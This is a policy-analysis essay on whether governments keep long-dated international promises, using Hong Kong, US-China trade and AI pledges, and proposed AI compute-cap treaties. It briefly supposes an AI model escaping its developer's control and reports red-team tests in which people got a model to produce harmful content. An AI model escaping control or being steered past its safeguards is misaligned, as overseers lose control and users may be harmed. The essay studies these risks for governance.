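China has made one promise that bears closely on whether statute can secure a commitment to a foreign state. In the Sino-British Joint Declaration, signed in December 1984, Britain agreed to hand over Hong Kong on 1 July 1997. China declared that the territory would have a high degree of autonomy, keep its capitalist system, courts and civil liberties, and elect its legislature. These policies were to remain unchanged for 50 years, until 2047. The National People's Congress approved the declaration in 1985, and the two governments registered it as a treaty with the United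 Nations.

The declaration also required China to put these policies into domestic law. The congress did so in 1990 with the Basic Law, Hong Kong's constitutional statute, which repeats the 50-year guarantee for the capitalist system and way of life and bars amendments that contradict China's established policies towards Hong Kong. On paper, Britain had both the treaty and the statute that a cautious state might ask for in a sunset bargain.

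The Basic Law's weakness is that the Standing Committee in Beijing has the final power to interpret it, though Hong Kong's courts can interpret it in deciding cases. In January 1999 Hong Kong's highest court claimed the authority to strike down acts of the national legislature that breached the Basic Law. Four weeks later, after protests from Beijing, the court said it did not question the committee's power of interpretation. That June the committee overrode part of the court's ruling at the request of the Hong Kong government, which feared large-scale migration from the mainland.

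The committee issued five interpretations of the Basic Law between 1999 and 2016. The last set strict requirements for legislators' oaths while a Hong Kong judge was still deciding whether two members who had altered theirs could keep their seats. Six elected legislators eventually lost their seats over their oaths.

After the mass protests of 2019, the Standing Committee imposed a national security law on Hong Kong on 30 June 2020, without a vote in the territory's legislature. In March 2021 it rewrote the electoral rules. Voters now directly elect 20 of 90 legislators, down from 35 of 70, and a committee vets every candidate.

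Britain and China give incompatible accounts of these changes. In March 2021 the British foreign secretary, Dominic Raab, declared that China was in ongoing non-compliance with the Joint Declaration. The British government considers the declaration a binding treaty and says the security law and electoral rules breach its guarantees of autonomy, rights and freedoms.

China says it is carrying out its policies on Hong Kong faithfully and that Hong Kong is an internal matter. In 2017 a foreign ministry spokesman, Lu Kang, called the Sino-British Joint Declaration a historical document with no practical significance. Chinese officials also argue that it gives Britain no right to supervise Hong Kong after the handover. They point out that every country has security laws, and that Hong Kong had failed for more than twenty years to pass those the Basic Law required.

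The text gives some support to parts of the Chinese case. China set out the 50-year policies as its own declaration, and the treaty contains no promise of universal suffrage. But both governments agreed in the treaty to implement its declarations, so it is hard to see how these could have lapsed in 1997, when the 50 years began. The particular breaches are more open to argument because the phrase "high degree of autonomy" can be read in different ways. The treaty provides no court or arbitrator to settle these questions, and Britain cannot take China to the International Court of Justice without China's consent.

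China has also kept much of what it promised for Hong Kong, mostly the parts that also benefit the mainland economy. Hong Kong still has its own currency, customs territory and commercial courts, and in 2022 Xi said there was no reason to change the policy of "one country, two systems". China has restricted political freedoms the most, and these benefited the party least.

The timing fits the simple model of *K* and *C*. In 1997 Hong Kong's economy was nearly a fifth the size of mainland China's, and frightening away its investors would have been very expensive. By 2020 it was less than 3 per cent of the size, so China had less to lose, while the protests had made the party see more danger in leaving Hong Kong alone. Britain responded by suspending its extradition treaty and letting many Hong Kong residents move to Britain, which did little to deter Beijing. Neither officials nor the public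 on the mainland visibly punished Xi for breaking China's promise to Britain.

China's promise to leave Hong Kong alone differs from a promise to lift a restriction because China could break it in any of 50 years, and it kept most of it for more than 20. A sunset bargain has one important date, so a government has fewer chances to build a record of compliance before that date. Hong Kong also shows that a domestic statute adds little when the body that wrote it can also interpret it.

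### What Xi said in 2015

Chinese leaders have also made personal pledges to the United States. At the White House on 25 September 2015, with President Obama beside him, Xi discussed China's building work in the Spratly Islands, which several countries claim in the South China Sea. He said that "China does not intend to pursue militarization" there.

By December 2016, the Asia Maritime Transparency Initiative, a research project in Washington, had found anti-aircraft guns in satellite images of all seven Chinese outposts. In May 2018 the Pentagon withdrew China's invitation to a naval exercise, citing anti-ship missiles, surface-to-air missiles and electronic jammers in the islands. In 2022 the American commander in the region said China had fully militarised at least three of them.

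Chinese officials deny that this broke any promise. They call the weapons defensive, say that any country may defend its own territory and blame American naval patrols for the tension. When the guns appeared, the defence ministry compared them to a slingshot that a householder readies when someone threatens him at the door. Xi had stated an intention, set no limit on weapons and never defined militarisation. Most American officials naturally understood him to be ruling out missiles, but his wording allowed China to argue that he had not. Chinese nationalists who noticed the difference between his words and the American reading would probably have been pleased.

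Xi and Obama also pledged that day that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets "with the intent of providing competitive advantages" to its companies. Unlike the remark about the Spratlys, this commitment was a shared text that both governments published.

The pledge also seemed to work for a while. *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by the security company FireEye, described a steep fall in the intrusions the company could trace to China, but the fall had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. FireEye also pointed to Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces and to American action, including criminal charges against five Chinese officers. Shortly before the summit, the Obama administration was preparing sanctions on Chinese companies. Fear of those sanctions, which belongs in *L*, explains Chinese restraint at least as well as Xi's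 wish to keep his word.

In November 2018 a senior official at the US National Security Agency said that China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed. The next month, American prosecutors charged two Chinese hackers with a long campaign against technology companies, and allied governments joined in the accusation. China denied it and accused the United States of large-scale hacking. To prove a breach, the United States had to show who was behind an intrusion and that the purpose was commercial, since the pledge did not cover ordinary spying. Showing that a country had broken a promise to lift export controls on a certain day would not require proof of intent.

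### The trade truce

The truce that ended the worst of the 2025 tariff war is closer to a sunset bargain, because it covers export controls and has set dates. It began in Geneva in May 2025 with a joint statement that The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures a Historic Trade Win* (2025) called the first on trade with China in many years. That August, Washington extended its suspension of higher tariffs to 10 November.

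The truce nearly collapsed before then. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued its rule on affiliates of listed companies at the end of September, and within two weeks China greatly widened its controls on rare earths. Trump and Xi repaired the damage in South Korea at the end of October. This time each government published its own account of what they had agreed.

Accounts of the deal differed on rare earth controls, the issue that mattered most to American manufacturers. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) recorded a Chinese commitment to "effectively eliminate" current and proposed controls, but AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reported that China had only paused its measures for a year. In return, Washington would hold back its higher tariffs, the affiliates rule and its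 measures against Chinese shipbuilding until 10 November 2026, according to Fox Business' *White House unveils details of 'historic' trade agreement with China*.

On 23 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the truce would run for two more months, to 10 January 2027. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's list of results from that week's summit, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), confirmed an extension but gave no end date. Beijing published the date in legal notices on 9 November, the day before the existing truce was due to expire. AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026) lists most of the Chinese measures.

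| What is on hold | Who suspended it | Until | How a breach would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra 24 per cent tariff on American goods | China | 10 January 2027 | Customs officers would start charging it |
| Wider controls on rare earths and related technology | China | 10 January 2027 | A new notice, or licences that slow down without one |
| Ban on dual-use exports to 16 American entities | China | 10 January 2027 | Unanswered or refused applications |
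| Some controls on dual-use exports to the United States | China | 27 January 2027 | A new notice, or slower licences |
| Export rule on affiliates of listed companies | United States | 10 January 2027 | Officials would start applying the rule |

Promises about export licences are much harder to check than promises about tariffs, which an importer would find broken at the port. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) quotes a commerce ministry spokesperson as saying that companies must still apply for licences to supply the 16 entities, and that the ministry will grant them to applicants who meet the requirements. The ministry could therefore approve almost no applications while leaving the suspension in force.

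That problem already affects rare earths. In September 2026, nearly a year after the White House announced the end of the controls, the two governments were still working on American shortages. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House's aim of returning shipments to "appropriate levels". Without an agreed tonnage, neither side can prove that the other has broken its pledge.

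It is easier to judge whether a country has kept a promise when the promise includes a number. China had promised to buy 25 million tonnes of American soybeans, and ChinaTechNews' *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026) reports that Bessent said China was meeting this commitment but falling short on a separate pledge to buy other farm products. For chips, a promise to approve a stated quantity by a stated date would similarly be easier to check than a promise to make a country eligible.

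China also has a complaint about the United States. After American courts ruled that the tariffs Trump imposed under emergency powers were invalid, his administration said it would replace them using Section 301, a different trade law. The Chinese cabinet's tariff commission warned in November that it might adjust China's tariffs in response. Washington could argue that the replacement tariffs leave the truce intact because they rest on a different law, even though Chinese exporters would pay the same amount.

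Both governments have kept the truce despite some provocation. On 16 November, a week after China extended most of its suspensions, Washington announced tighter limits on Chinese access to advanced chips. China still prolonged the suspension of some dual-use controls on 24 November, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). That suspension would otherwise have ended three days later, according to Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026).

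This restraint can be explained without audience costs, because each government can restore its restrictions within days and each would suffer quickly if the other did. *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (Ma, 2026), published by the state-run Global Times, quotes nobody threatening to punish Beijing for inconsistency. The Chinese experts it quotes urge Washington to stop using new restrictions as bargaining leverage.

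In a sunset bargain, the state that had restrained itself first would have no such immediate response. Also, if the two governments do nothing by 10 January, the restrictions return, whereas under a sunset they would end. AsiaOne reported that the truce's future would probably depend on another meeting between Trump and Xi at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### AI pledges at two summits

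The two leaders' AI promises are less detailed than the truce. Chen (2026) reported in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* that in early September 2026 the governments were preparing for talks in the middle of the month, the first official ones devoted only to AI since Trump returned to office. At the Washington summit later that month, they agreed to formalize the dialogue and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

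Both governments published these two commitments in nearly the same words, which they did not do for rare earths. The White House used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", and said that both countries had agreed to adopt it. The Chinese list uses "AI" throughout. The difference is probably harmless in a promise to talk, but in a treaty that capped or released technology, the two terms could cover different sets of models.

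The promise to hold another exchange in November was easy to check, and the governments seem to have kept it. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), an 11 November report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, cites Bessent as saying the dialogue had begun. The incident channel is harder to judge. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it was unclear which incidents would call for its use or what each side would have to tell the other. Neither published text gives a date for opening it. If a Chinese model escaped its developer's control and Beijing said nothing, Washington could complain but could not point to a rule Beijing had broken.

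After the Shenzhen summit on 19 November, the two governments' public accounts had less in common.

| Pledge | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue (September) | Next exchange "by November 2026" | Next exchange "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel (September) | To be set up for "SI incidents" | To be set up for "AI incidents" |
| Guardrails and human control of military AI (November) | Described by Trump and Bessent in interviews | No specific safety mechanism in the foreign ministry's account, as EconoTimes reported it |

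Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that they "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Because the guardrails are undefined, neither country could clearly violate them, and a domestic audience has nothing to hold a leader to.

The pledge on military AI has more content. It has a precedent from Lima in November 2024, when Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments recorded this in their written accounts. The 2026 pledge covers much more than nuclear weapons, but there is less public documentation of it. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the pledge will work.

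Bessent described the promise in more than one way. He said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and also that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. Suppose an officer launches a swarm of armed drones and the software then chooses each target. The country has kept its promise under the second, narrower wording, because a human launched the operation, but under the first it breaks the promise each time the software selects a target alone. Another government watching the drones could not tell whether a person or the software had chosen the targets.

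## Why breaking a distant promise to foreign states may cost little

People who propose international limits on AI have explained in detail how governments would count chips and inspect data centres, but have written much less about how the limits would end. Finke looked for guidance in eight sets of past agreements, on subjects from warships to the ozone layer. Some ran for fixed terms, but none contained criteria for ending the whole treaty. They mainly set out how a dissatisfied member could leave.

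### How the proposals would end restrictions

Under Finke's own proposal, members would cap training compute and set up a new organisation, which would have five years to work out conditions for raising the cap. The conditions would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. If members could not agree on conditions within that time, they could extend the cap by two years or end it. If they did agree, the cap would rise in stages as the world met the conditions. A state might therefore receive only a list of conditions after five years of restraint.

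A member could leave early on four months' notice by citing extraordinary events. Finke chose four months because that is about the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre, so members could respond if an outsider started building one.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that expects superintelligent AI built with current methods to cause human extinction, wants a much longer halt. Its *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, with no end date. Members would review the treaty every three years. A majority of a 15-member council could change the training threshold, but any single member could block an amendment to the treaty. A member leaving the treaty would have to give a year's notice and, during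 that year, hand over or disable its large clusters of AI chips and its chip-making equipment.

Under MIRI's draft, the treaty's agency would also normally approve sales of AI chips between members from the start and refuse sales to outsiders. A state that joined would have to accept monitoring of its chips, but it would not have to wait years for permission to buy them.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), who work on technical governance at MIRI, suggest conditions that might end such a halt. These include a research field with a years-long record of solving problems in alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend), an established consensus that its methods work, and strong controls on misuse. The researchers think a five-year pause might be too short and that the halt could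 last for decades.

In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) propose a "conditional" treaty that would restrict models one at a time. Government AI safety institutes would set a compute threshold and test models above it during development. If they judged a model's risk unacceptable, the government concerned would have to pause that model's development. The recommended terms include no duration or withdrawal clause. Scholefield and colleagues note that some other researchers doubt states could ratify any such treaty soon.

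Finke's proposal, MIRI's draft and the conditional treaty all leave open how members would approve the agreement at home. An American president might therefore join without a Senate vote.

Finke's proposal comes closest to a sunset bargain because it has a date. Suppose the United States, its NATO allies and China signed it in January 2027, and Washington also promised to lift its chip controls on China in step with the cap, starting in January 2032. The promise on chip controls is not part of Finke's proposal.

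### The leader who inherits the promise

Trump's term ends in January 2029, so a successor would have to decide on the release in January 2032, ten months before the presidential election. If the members extended the cap by two years, the decision would come in January 2034, a year into the next presidential term.

Some of the best evidence on promises that outlast a leader comes from military alliances. In *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009) studied bilateral alliances between 1919 and 2001. When a new leader drew support from different domestic groups than the previous one, non-democracies were more likely to abandon an alliance before its scheduled end, but democracies were not. On this evidence, an American promise should survive a new leader with different backers better than a Chinese promise would.

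In *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change*, Leeds and Mattes (2022) found that democracies also tend to keep steadier policies on economic sanctions and in UN General Assembly votes. They argue that the way democracies choose leaders and make policy gives a new leader less reason and less opportunity to change course. Trade was an exception, as new leaders with different supporters were more likely to change policy in both democracies and non-democracies. Rosendorff and Smith (2015) found that new leaders in autocracies greatly raise the risk of disputes at the World Trade Organization, while new leaders in democracies do not. These findings can both be right, because a government can change its trade policy without provoking a formal complaint.

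Policy continuity helps democracies honour their alliances, but lifting chip controls would require a change in policy. If democracies tend to continue sanctions under new leaders, they may continue export controls too, whatever an earlier president promised. Continuity would favour lifting the controls only if they ended automatically, as they would under a statute that lapses unless Congress renews it. These findings are also averages, and one election can change a great deal, as the American exit from the Iran deal in 2018 shows.

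Foreign governments could give the successor a personal reason to keep the promise. The political scientists Fiona McGillivray and Alastair Smith developed a theory of leader-specific punishment, which they apply to agreements between states in *The Impact of Leadership Turnover and Domestic Institutions on International Cooperation* (2005). In their theory, if a leader cheats, foreign governments refuse to cooperate until that leader leaves office. Citizens who want cooperation restored then have a reason to remove the leader, provided that doing so is not too difficult or risky.

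A president who kept the controls in 2032 could be punished this way even though someone else had made the promise. But under the theory, each new leader also gets a fresh start, which limits the damage. A president near the end of a final term might lose only a year or two of cooperation with China. The president who signed in 2027 would have left office before the breach and would lose nothing.

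### Foreign beneficiaries and American voters

The Chinese companies that would receive the chips have no votes in American elections. For the American Compass AI and China Survey (2026), the polling firm YouGov asked 1,000 Americans in May 2026 about selling AI chips to China. American Compass, a policy group, campaigns for a complete ban, but the questions included arguments on both sides. Of those surveyed, 58 per cent wanted to sell China no AI chips, 33 per cent would sell only less advanced ones, and 9 per cent would sell the most advanced. Among Republicans, 67 per cent supported a complete ban, as did 50 per cent of Democrats.

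Other polls from 2026 found similar results. Montanaro (2026) reports in *As Trump goes to China, what do Americans say about tariffs* that seven in ten adults would prohibit American companies from selling sensitive high-tech products to China. The AI Policy Institute's *Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds* (2026) reports that 66 per cent of likely voters supported the AI OVERWATCH Act and 13 per cent opposed it.

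Many people may not hold these views strongly. In an April 2025 survey on restricting China's access to critical technologies, 44 per cent chose the neutral answer, 40 per cent approved and 17 per cent disapproved, according to Verasight's *China tech-access restrictions leave many Americans undecided* (2025). In Chaudoin's trade experiment, an international agreement mattered mainly to people without firm views, so a promise might influence some of the undecided.

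Many Americans also like the idea of a deal. In the YouGov survey, 66 per cent wanted Trump to seek more economic cooperation with China, and only 12 per cent wanted a harder line. In the poll Montanaro reports, seven in ten favoured lower tariffs on China in exchange for larger Chinese purchases of American farm products. Some people who oppose chip sales might accept them in exchange for five years of Chinese restraint, but these polls did not include that question.

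Lifting the training cap would help American developers as well as foreign ones, but a promise to do so might still be unpopular. In April 2026 most voters said they preferred stricter AI rules even if China might take the lead, according to Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026). Jones (2026) reports a similar result in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, from a poll that a coalition of creative organisations commissioned. ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) found that even among Republican voters, 77 per cent supported a plan for the government to test advanced AI systems before release. A president could cite this support for strict rules to justify keeping the cap past its date, and distrust of China to justify keeping the chip controls.

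American chip makers would gain from the release and could lobby officials for it, but would find it harder to persuade the public.

### A breach that nobody has to announce

A president who wants to keep export controls past the promised date can leave them in place, whereas one who leaves a treaty has to tell the other members. Exporters would still need licences on that date, just as they had the day before.

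Few voters would be watching whether the government kept its promise. In the poll that Montanaro reports, 42 per cent of Americans said they followed news about US–China relations at least somewhat closely, compared with 70 per cent for the economy. Even fewer would probably notice that officials had not acted on a batch of chip licences, unless exporters or the Chinese government complained loudly.

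Reporting dates could make the breach easier to see. MIRI's draft would require members to register their large chip clusters within 120 days and update the register at least every 90 days. A sunset bargain could similarly require the United States to publish the number of licence applications it had received, approved and refused. But governments can also miss reporting dates without drawing much criticism. Members of the Paris Agreement had to submit new climate plans by February 2025, and Finke notes that only 57 of 194 had done so by September. No single government stands out when 137 are late, but a missing report would be more conspicuous in an agreement that depended on two great powers.

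Negotiators could also make silence count as approval. Under MIRI's draft, a medium-sized training run may go ahead if the agency has not replied within 30 days. If chip licences followed the same rule, officials who wanted to block an application would have to refuse it openly. However, the draft lets the agency extend this deadline repeatedly by giving notice that it needs more time, and an American licensing office with that power could delay a release for years.

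*Treaty-Following AI* proposes a more speculative solution, in which governments use AI agents designed to refuse any instruction that would breach a chosen treaty. This could make promises to share the benefits of AI nearly irrevocable. But a government that wanted to break its promise could replace the agents, unless the treaty gave someone else the power to stop it.

### Deciding whether AI is safe enough

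In Finke's proposal, members have to agree on the conditions for raising the cap, so the United States could reject any conditions the new organisation suggested. If unanimity looks too unlikely, Finke would let a named group of members decide, and the United States would probably insist on belonging to it.

Governments could also disagree about whether the world had met the conditions. Finke considers the possible condition that someone develops a capable AI system that resists attempts to make it produce harmful content. In one trial, testers spent about 3,000 hours in total attacking a system, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. In a later challenge that anyone could enter, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. If the condition had been that no tester could succeed on all ten, the system would have met it in the trial but not in the later challenge.

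The conditions Scher and colleagues suggest would be even harder to judge. Two governments could argue for years about whether experts had reached an "established consensus". Finke expects that surveying American and Chinese experts today would produce many contradictory answers about AI's risks and how to address them.

The new organisation could also give a leader an excuse. Snyder and Borghard note that leaders who retreat from a threat sometimes say they are deferring to a neutral party, as the British prime minister Anthony Eden deferred to President Eisenhower over Suez. An American president could say that the organisation's experts had advised waiting. If the experts instead announced that it was safe to proceed, the president would lose this excuse and would have to overrule them in public. Both governments would therefore care a great deal about who appointed the experts.

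### Security reasons for delay

The same chip would probably be more useful to China in 2032 than in 2027. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls to a third each year. If that continued for five years, one chip in 2032 could do the training work of 243 (3⁵) in 2027. Finke's cap would not stop this, because it limits computing power but not research. So *K*, the gain from keeping the restriction, could grow while China waited. Negotiators could allow for a predictable trend when they set the terms, but a president could still describe it in 2032 as a new danger.

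Governments have used security arguments to leave treaties before. When George W. Bush announced the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, he said the treaty "hinders our government's ability to develop ways to protect our people" from missile attacks by terrorists or rogue states. Finke's withdrawal clause is mainly for cases where a country outside the agreement is about to catch up. A leading state's intelligence agencies might give it some evidence of this in almost any year.

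American voters would probably be receptive to a security argument. In ARI's poll, 83 per cent of Republican voters were at least somewhat concerned that foreign adversaries, terrorists or criminals could exploit advanced AI. The AI Policy Institute found that 64 per cent of likely voters would restrict advanced chip sales "when national security requires it", while 25 per cent preferred to maximise exports. That question was worded as if the security need were already established, as a president's announcement would be. In the experiments by Levy and colleagues, citing new information removed the measured penalty for breaking a promise to stay out of a war.

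Some delays would be justified, and China might agree to them if it could see the evidence. But if the evidence was secret, China could not tell a real danger from a pretext.

### Delay, notice and blame in the inequality

A leader keeps a promise if *K* is less than *A* + *L*, the audience cost plus other losses such as foreign retaliation. When the promise falls due years later, much of the audience cost may never reach the leader in office. Let *d* be the share that survives the delay, since voters forget and the officials who made the promise retire. Let *n* be the chance that people at home notice the breach, and *b* the share of the blame that falls on the leader in office. The leader then keeps the promise if

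*K* < (*d* × *n* × *b* × *A*) + *L*.

The three fractions do not apply to *L*. The foreign government will certainly notice that it has not received its chips, and it can retaliate against whoever is in office.

The trade-minded leader in the original example would gain 2 by keeping the controls but lose 4, made up of an audience cost of 3 and other losses of 1, and so kept the promise. Suppose that 60 per cent of the audience cost survives five years, the chance that the breach is noticed is 40 per cent, and a successor bears 30 per cent of the blame. Together these multiply the audience cost by 0.072, reducing it from 3 to about 0.2. A successor with the same preferences would break the promise, since the total loss of about 1.2 is now less than the gain of 2. The table shows what it would take to change that decision.

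| Change to the example | Remaining audience cost | Total penalty | Choice when *K* is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.22 | 1.22 | Breaks it |
| None of the audience cost fades | 0.36 | 1.36 | Breaks it |
| The original audience cost doubles to 6 | 0.43 | 1.43 | Breaks it |
| The public is certain to notice | 0.54 | 1.54 | Breaks it |
| The successor bears all the blame | 0.72 | 1.72 | Breaks it |
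| The public is certain to notice and the successor bears all the blame | 1.80 | 2.80 | Keeps it |
| Other losses double to 2 | 0.22 | 2.22 | Keeps it |

Of the three fractions, blame matters most here because it starts lowest. But *L* matters more than any of them, because each extra point of *L* adds a full point to the penalty, while an extra point of *A* adds only 0.07. With the fractions unchanged, *A* would have to rise from 3 to about 14 for audience costs alone to make the leader keep the promise. Reducing *K* is as effective as increasing *L*. If lost chip sales mattered enough to the leader to bring *K* down from 2 to 1, the leader would keep the promise even with the smallest penalty in the table.

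Negotiators could require each new leader to reaffirm the promise publicly within a few months of taking office. A successor who reaffirmed it and later broke it would take more of the blame, because the promise would be partly their own. If a new president refused to reaffirm it in 2029, China would have almost three years' warning and could reconsider its own restraint while it still had much of it left to withhold.

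People other than voters might also notice a delay. Senators who had approved the agreement and companies waiting to sell chips would know the date, as would the governments of the other NATO members, which would have signed the same agreement. Some of these governments might trust Washington less in later bargains, which would add to *L*. Others might be relieved, because an ally that shares Washington's worries about China might quietly prefer a delay. The Netherlands, for example, has cooperated with American chip controls.

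Finke's time limit would give China its strongest response. Extending the cap takes agreement, so if the United States kept its chip controls in 2032, China could refuse an extension and resume large training runs. This would add to *L* immediately, while the president who had broken the promise was still in office. MIRI's draft has no such time limit. Its main penalty, the loss of a country's chips, applies to members that leave, so a member that stayed and blocked any relaxation of the limits would keep its chips.

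The further ahead the United States was, the less it would have to fear from that response. *Treaty-Following AI* warns that a leading state could easily go back on a promise to share AI's benefits if the gap in capabilities grew very large. A cap on training would restrain both countries, but five years of chip controls could leave China with much less computing power to use once the cap ended. That would weaken the threat China was relying on to get the controls lifted.
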